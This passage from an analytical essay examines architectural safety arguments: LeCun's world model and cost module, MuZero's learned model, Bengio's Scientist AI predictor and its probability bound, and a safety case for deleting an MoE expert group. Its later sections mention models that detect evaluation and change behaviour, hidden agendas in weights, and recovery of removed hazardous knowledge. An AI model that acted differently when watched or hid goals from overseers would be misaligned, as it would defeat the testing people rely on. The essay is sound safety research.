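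Restricting the training data can fail in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. When a network had seen only half of the ten digits, its compressed codes still held enough information to reconstruct the other half with low error, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes. Showing that a network never saw a 3 in training therefore doesn't establish that it can't represent one.

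### LeCun's world model, cost and actor

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made one of the best-known cases for safety through architecture. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system with separate modules that choose an action in these steps:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
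2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is.
5. The actor revises its actions to lower the total cost, and then begins to carry them out.

The cost of a predicted state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \text{IC}(s) + \text{TC}(s)$$

The intrinsic cost, IC, covers immediate harms such as damage to the machine or a breach of a fixed rule of behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* calls this part "hard-wired and immutable". The critic, TC, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

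LeCun has repeated the safety claim in later talks. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he adds that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make objective-driven systems safe by construction.

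The contrast with fine-tuning has some merit. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely, but no separate part of the model has to check each one. In LeCun's design, every plan made by this procedure passes through the cost module, and training cannot change the intrinsic cost. These properties come from the design's structure, but the accuracy of the perception module, the world model and the critic depends on training, and the intrinsic cost gets its information about the future from the world model.

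A hypothetical robot carries trays past people. Its fixed cost function adds 1 for each second a plan takes, plus 1,000 if the robot comes within a metre of anyone.

| Plan | Time (seconds) | True closest distance (metres) | Predicted closest distance (metres) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Go straight | 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5 |

The robot goes straight and passes 40 centimetres from someone, although the hard-wired rule works as written. With a correct prediction, the second plan's cost would have been 1,005.

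Searching for the quickest plan makes such errors more dangerous than their average rate suggests. Suppose 1,000 unsafe plans are quicker than the best safe one, and the world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rating each as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe plan gets through is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. If one does, the actor will choose it over every safe plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes this problem and calls such plans "false treasures" because they look good only in the model.

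For the trained parts, LeCun mainly proposes a better way to learn. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. He wants it to learn an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and to predict within that representation instead of predicting every pixel. The 2022 design would also make several predictions when the future is uncertain, so a driver can slow down in case another car fails to stop.

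These ideas may well make world models more accurate, but they also create gaps. LeCun points out that training can collapse, with the network producing the same representation for every input, which makes prediction trivially easy. A less extreme failure, in which the representation loses only some important details, would be harder to notice. The training objective doesn't distinguish unpredictable details that are irrelevant, such as the flutter of leaves, from ones that matter, such as a toddler's next step, and a fixed cost function can't act on anything the representation leaves out.

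In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). That is a good reason to want a world model, but it doesn't show that a module called a world model predicts consequences well enough, especially for plans unlike those it learned from.

### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a test of that question. It matched the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules to use in its search. Instead, it learns a model and uses it to search for good moves before acting. The model is trained to predict three quantities that help in choosing a move: the reward, the value of the position and the moves that the search would favour. It is not trained to predict what the board or screen will look like. All parts of the program are trained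 together.

Some theory suggests that this should work. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a mild smoothness assumption, that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of the model's error in predicting values. The proof covers the program's own way of playing, but a planner also needs to evaluate other ways of playing to find out whether they are better or worse.

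He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well the learned model does this. They trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft in the simulator Lunar Lander, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real rewards $r_k$ with the rewards $u_k$ that the model predicted:

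$$\text{error} = \left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_k \right|$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Without this weighting, if the model predicts rewards of 1, 1 and 1 but a crash makes the real rewards 1, 1 and −10, the predicted total is 3, the real total is −8, and the error is 11.

The model's errors in evaluating MuZero's own behaviour were close to zero over short stretches and grew steadily over longer ones, though the longest was only five or ten steps. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better play that MuZero learned later.

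MuZero's search normally favours moves suggested by its policy network, a separate part of the program that has learned what the search tends to choose. In the next experiment, He and colleagues removed this guidance, gave all moves equal preference and estimated the value of distant positions by random play within the model. On the pole task, this search worked to some extent with the learned model, but much less well than with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model.

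The part called a model predicts the results of familiar behaviour fairly well, but it doesn't do everything its name implies. The policy network keeps the search close to that familiar behaviour. He et al. suggest that much of the model's benefit may come from helping the program represent positions well, and that planning may contribute less than expected.

A safety argument of the form "the system predicts the consequences of a plan before it acts" depends above all on accurate predictions for strange plans, which people are least likely to have foreseen. MuZero's model was least reliable on such plans. The result doesn't carry over directly to LeCun's design, which would train its world model on a different objective, and He and colleagues suspect that richer training signals may generalise better. The three tasks are also simple and fully predictable, but the researchers could check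 the model against the true rules, which nobody can do for a world model of a city street.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, has no actor. It answers questions and is meant to have no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine combines them to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$. Ideally, Bayes' rule gives exactly one correct probability for each consistent question, so the system can't choose an answer for its effect on the world. The paper acknowledges that a trained network will only approximate this ideal.

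Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so the predictor can learn from what people write without taking it as fact or learning to imitate it. The dataset is fixed, and no correction during training may depend on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. A guardrail written in ordinary code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

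| Claim | Kind of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor keeps no memory between questions | Structural | Its design includes none |
| Training never rewards the effects of its answers | Fact about the training procedure | Developers can inspect the code and data |
| Its probabilities are close to the ideal ones | Learned function | Proofs for unlimited computing power, with assumptions about language |
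| It doesn't systematically hide a danger | Learned function | A bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
| The guardrail withholds risky answers | Fixed rule applied to learned estimates | The two claims above |

The lack of memory is guaranteed, but that guarantee may be too weak. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a hidden agent could try to work out its situation from the question itself. The suggested remedies are to leave the AI out of the question, or to ask about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect. The 2026 design lets the guardrail's questions include a history of earlier ones. This may help it detect slow, cumulative harm, but it also restores some of the information that the lack of memory withheld.

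The 2025 paper also argues that simple theories have an advantage. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability, so a theory that takes ten more bits to include a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable. This penalty applies to the theories the system considers, which are written as statements, but it doesn't rule out a goal-directed process in the weights of the network that evaluates them. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility and require the predictor to reason partly through explicit statements that people can read. They concede that it might encode beliefs that never appear in those statements, much as a concept unit can leak information beyond the concept it is named for.

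### What the safety bound requires

The 2026 argument responds to these doubts with a theorem about probability. Call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that each band contains predictors that fit the ideal probabilities about equally well. The theorem states that at any point in training

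$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest fraction of predictors in any band that are dangerous before training, when the weights are random. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

The theorem follows because the overall probability is an average over the bands, and no band can contribute a share above $C \times R$. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is simple algebra once one accepts the main requirement, that a finite $C$ exists. A useful bound also needs $C$ and $R$ to be small, and the argument that they are is informal.

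They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 people over 100 critical turns of conversation each, which requires the predictor to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

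But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 has learned to treat anything phrased in a caring tone as harmless. That flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, so $R$ would be at least $10^{-4}$. The dispute is therefore over how often one learned habit can produce errors that add up to a disaster, which can't be settled by counting the errors.

The argument for a small $C$ is stronger. Since training gives no reward for the effects of an answer, it does not directly favour predictors that steer the world. This removes a known way that systems may acquire goals, and reviewers could check that it has been removed. Dangerous habits could still be accidentally linked to ordinary accuracy. For example, the tone of a message might be a useful clue to harm almost everywhere in the training data.

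Nobody can compute either number directly. Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so sampling more of them won't show what share of the accurate ones is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

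The guardrail needs a separate assumption because small risks can accumulate. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, the odds rise by about 1 per cent per answer, but if the effects of 1,000 answers add up, the log-odds rise by 10 and the odds grow about 22,000-fold. The guardrail also relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks, so if the predictor underestimates a danger, the guardrail may approve bad advice. A second copy trained on the same data could make the same mistake.

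No trained system has all these properties yet, so there is none to measure, and Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for how the training data should be sorted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also planned a short-term version that fine-tunes an existing language model, which would bring in the human imitation that the full design is meant to avoid. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof that a system is safe in the world depends on a model of the world. In Bengio's short-term plans, that model is itself a neural network. The 2026 paper suggests using another AI, designed to follow established engineering practice, and having people check its proofs without using AI. Such checks can find a mistake in a proof, but not a false assumption about the world.

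### A safety case for a removed group of experts

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers have long written them for installations such as nuclear plants. A typical one divides a main claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and lists the assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge any part separately. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the Scientist AI argument as a formal safety case. It says that the case rests on assumptions, is not an absolute guarantee and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

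A developer who wants to release an MoE model might argue that its hazardous knowledge of viruses sits in one group of experts, which has been removed. This is too vague as a main claim because it doesn't specify a use or a level of risk. A better main claim would be that people who download the model can't get significantly more help with making a dangerous virus than from a model that was never trained on the subject. That claim depends on several others.

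| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The experts are gone | The released file lacks their parameters |
| They held the knowledge | Removing them does far more harm on virology than removing random groups of equal size, on more than one set of texts and by more than one measure |
| Little of the knowledge remains | The reduced model does no better on hazardous tasks than a model trained without such texts |
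| Users can't draw out what remains | Skilled testers fail with varied prompts, languages and formats |
| Users can't restore it cheaply | Retraining takes about as much data and computing as it does for the model trained without such texts |
| Later changes don't bring it back | The same tests give the same results after every further stage of training |

The first claim is about the model's structure and is easy to check. Salomone and colleagues confirmed that blocking experts in Command A+ reduced the number of tokens that used them from thousands to zero. Blocking is enough for an experiment, but anyone with the full model file could reverse it, so the experts would have to be deleted before a release.

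The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Most tests of specialisation measure whether a group is selective, which indicates how much useful ability a developer would lose by removing it. Safety depends on how much hazardous ability remains. Even the Arabic group, the only clear pass in Command A+, would not support a safety case that relied on removing Arabic. Without that group, the model's perplexity on Arabic text was 49, roughly equivalent to choosing among 49 equally likely tokens. Its vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so the model retained considerable ability in Arabic. Salomone and colleagues did not test any group linked to hazardous abilities.

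A low score on a virology exam would not by itself support the third claim. The knowledge may have survived while the removal damaged the model's ability to give answers in the expected form, as probably happened with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Testers should also measure the probability the model assigns to correct answers and let it answer in its own words. They should include tasks that combine several harmless facts, because a model may be able to infer some of the removed knowledge from them. If the product can search the web, the safety argument must also cover what it can look up.

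Relearning is the most demanding test, and it is essential for a model that anyone can download. Cloud and colleagues cite several studies in which a tiny number of training examples restored knowledge that ordinary methods had removed. In one, Lo and colleagues found that models quickly relearned a concept after researchers cut out the parts linked to it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that one reason is the difficulty of finding exactly the right parts after training, a search that gradient routing avoids.

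A fair relearning test varies the data, the learning rate and the amount of training, since a single weak attempt proves little. Some attempts should use hazardous texts, some related but harmless ones, and some only general text, because the developer will probably retrain on general text to repair the damage. The test also needs a comparison model that was never trained on the subject, because every capable model can learn virology eventually. If the reduced model learns it ten times faster than the comparison model, much of the knowledge was probably still there.

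The developer has to repeat these tests after teaching the model to follow instructions, adding a new expert or compressing the weights. The original experts will still be gone after these changes, but their absence doesn't show what the other experts have learned since.

If the model passes every test, the developer can claim that testers with a stated budget, data and level of skill did not recover the removed knowledge. Whether that is enough depends on the possible harm. It might justify releasing a model after removing its detailed knowledge of credit-card fraud, but not a model whose failure could help start a pandemic.

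### Why people want structural arguments

A defender of arguments from design can reply that this list demands the impossible. There are $10^{250}$ possible prompts of just 50 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, and no test will ever cover more than a sliver of them. Rare failures are a problem even for ordinary inputs. If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

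$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100,000 perfect results, a system in use ten million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. The formula also assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, which an attacker will make sure they don't. And as Bengio and colleagues note, some models can now detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A structural guarantee, by contrast, covers every input at once, including those that nobody has imagined.

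This is a good reason to want structural guarantees, but it does little to justify treating a module's intended purpose as one. A guarantee covers only what it states. A guarantee that no signal travels from a module to the valve covers all inputs. The claim that a module recognises dangerous settings is about a trained network, and showing that network as a separate module in a diagram doesn't extend the claim to untested inputs.

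Design can still make testing far more powerful. Suppose the safety module in the chemical plant has no memory and receives only 16 on-off signals from sensors. Engineers can then test all $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible inputs and fully establish the missing premise, even if the module is a neural network that nobody understands. If the 16 signals come from another trained network that interprets video, the uncertainty is about that network instead, but it is limited to 16 yes-or-no judgements, and people can check each one against the facts.

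A sound structural argument also gives the tests a better target. If harm really can't occur while M does its job, then

$$P(H) \le P(M \text{ fails})$$

and researchers can look for failures of M, which may be far more common and much safer to study than the harm itself. In the robot example, they could compare predicted and actual distances thousands of times a day without anyone being hurt, and stop the robot when the errors grow. Following MuZero's example, they could also restrict the search to plans similar to those on which the world model has proved accurate, at the price of missing some better ones.

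Engineers can also use test results to correct the design. If a module recovers a blocked input from other signals, they can block those too or stop relying on the block. If two safety modules fail on the same inputs, they can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Two modules that each fail once in 1,000 uses would both fail on the same use once in a million if their failures were independent, but once in 1,000 if they always failed together.

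None of this is enough to support a safety argument about a broad role such as "plans responsibly" or "understands the consequences". A module with such a role has inputs too varied to list, and people can't write down the correct output for each. For now, the combination works best for a module that has few inputs, a job that people can state exactly, and a fixed rule that limits what it can do when it is wrong.
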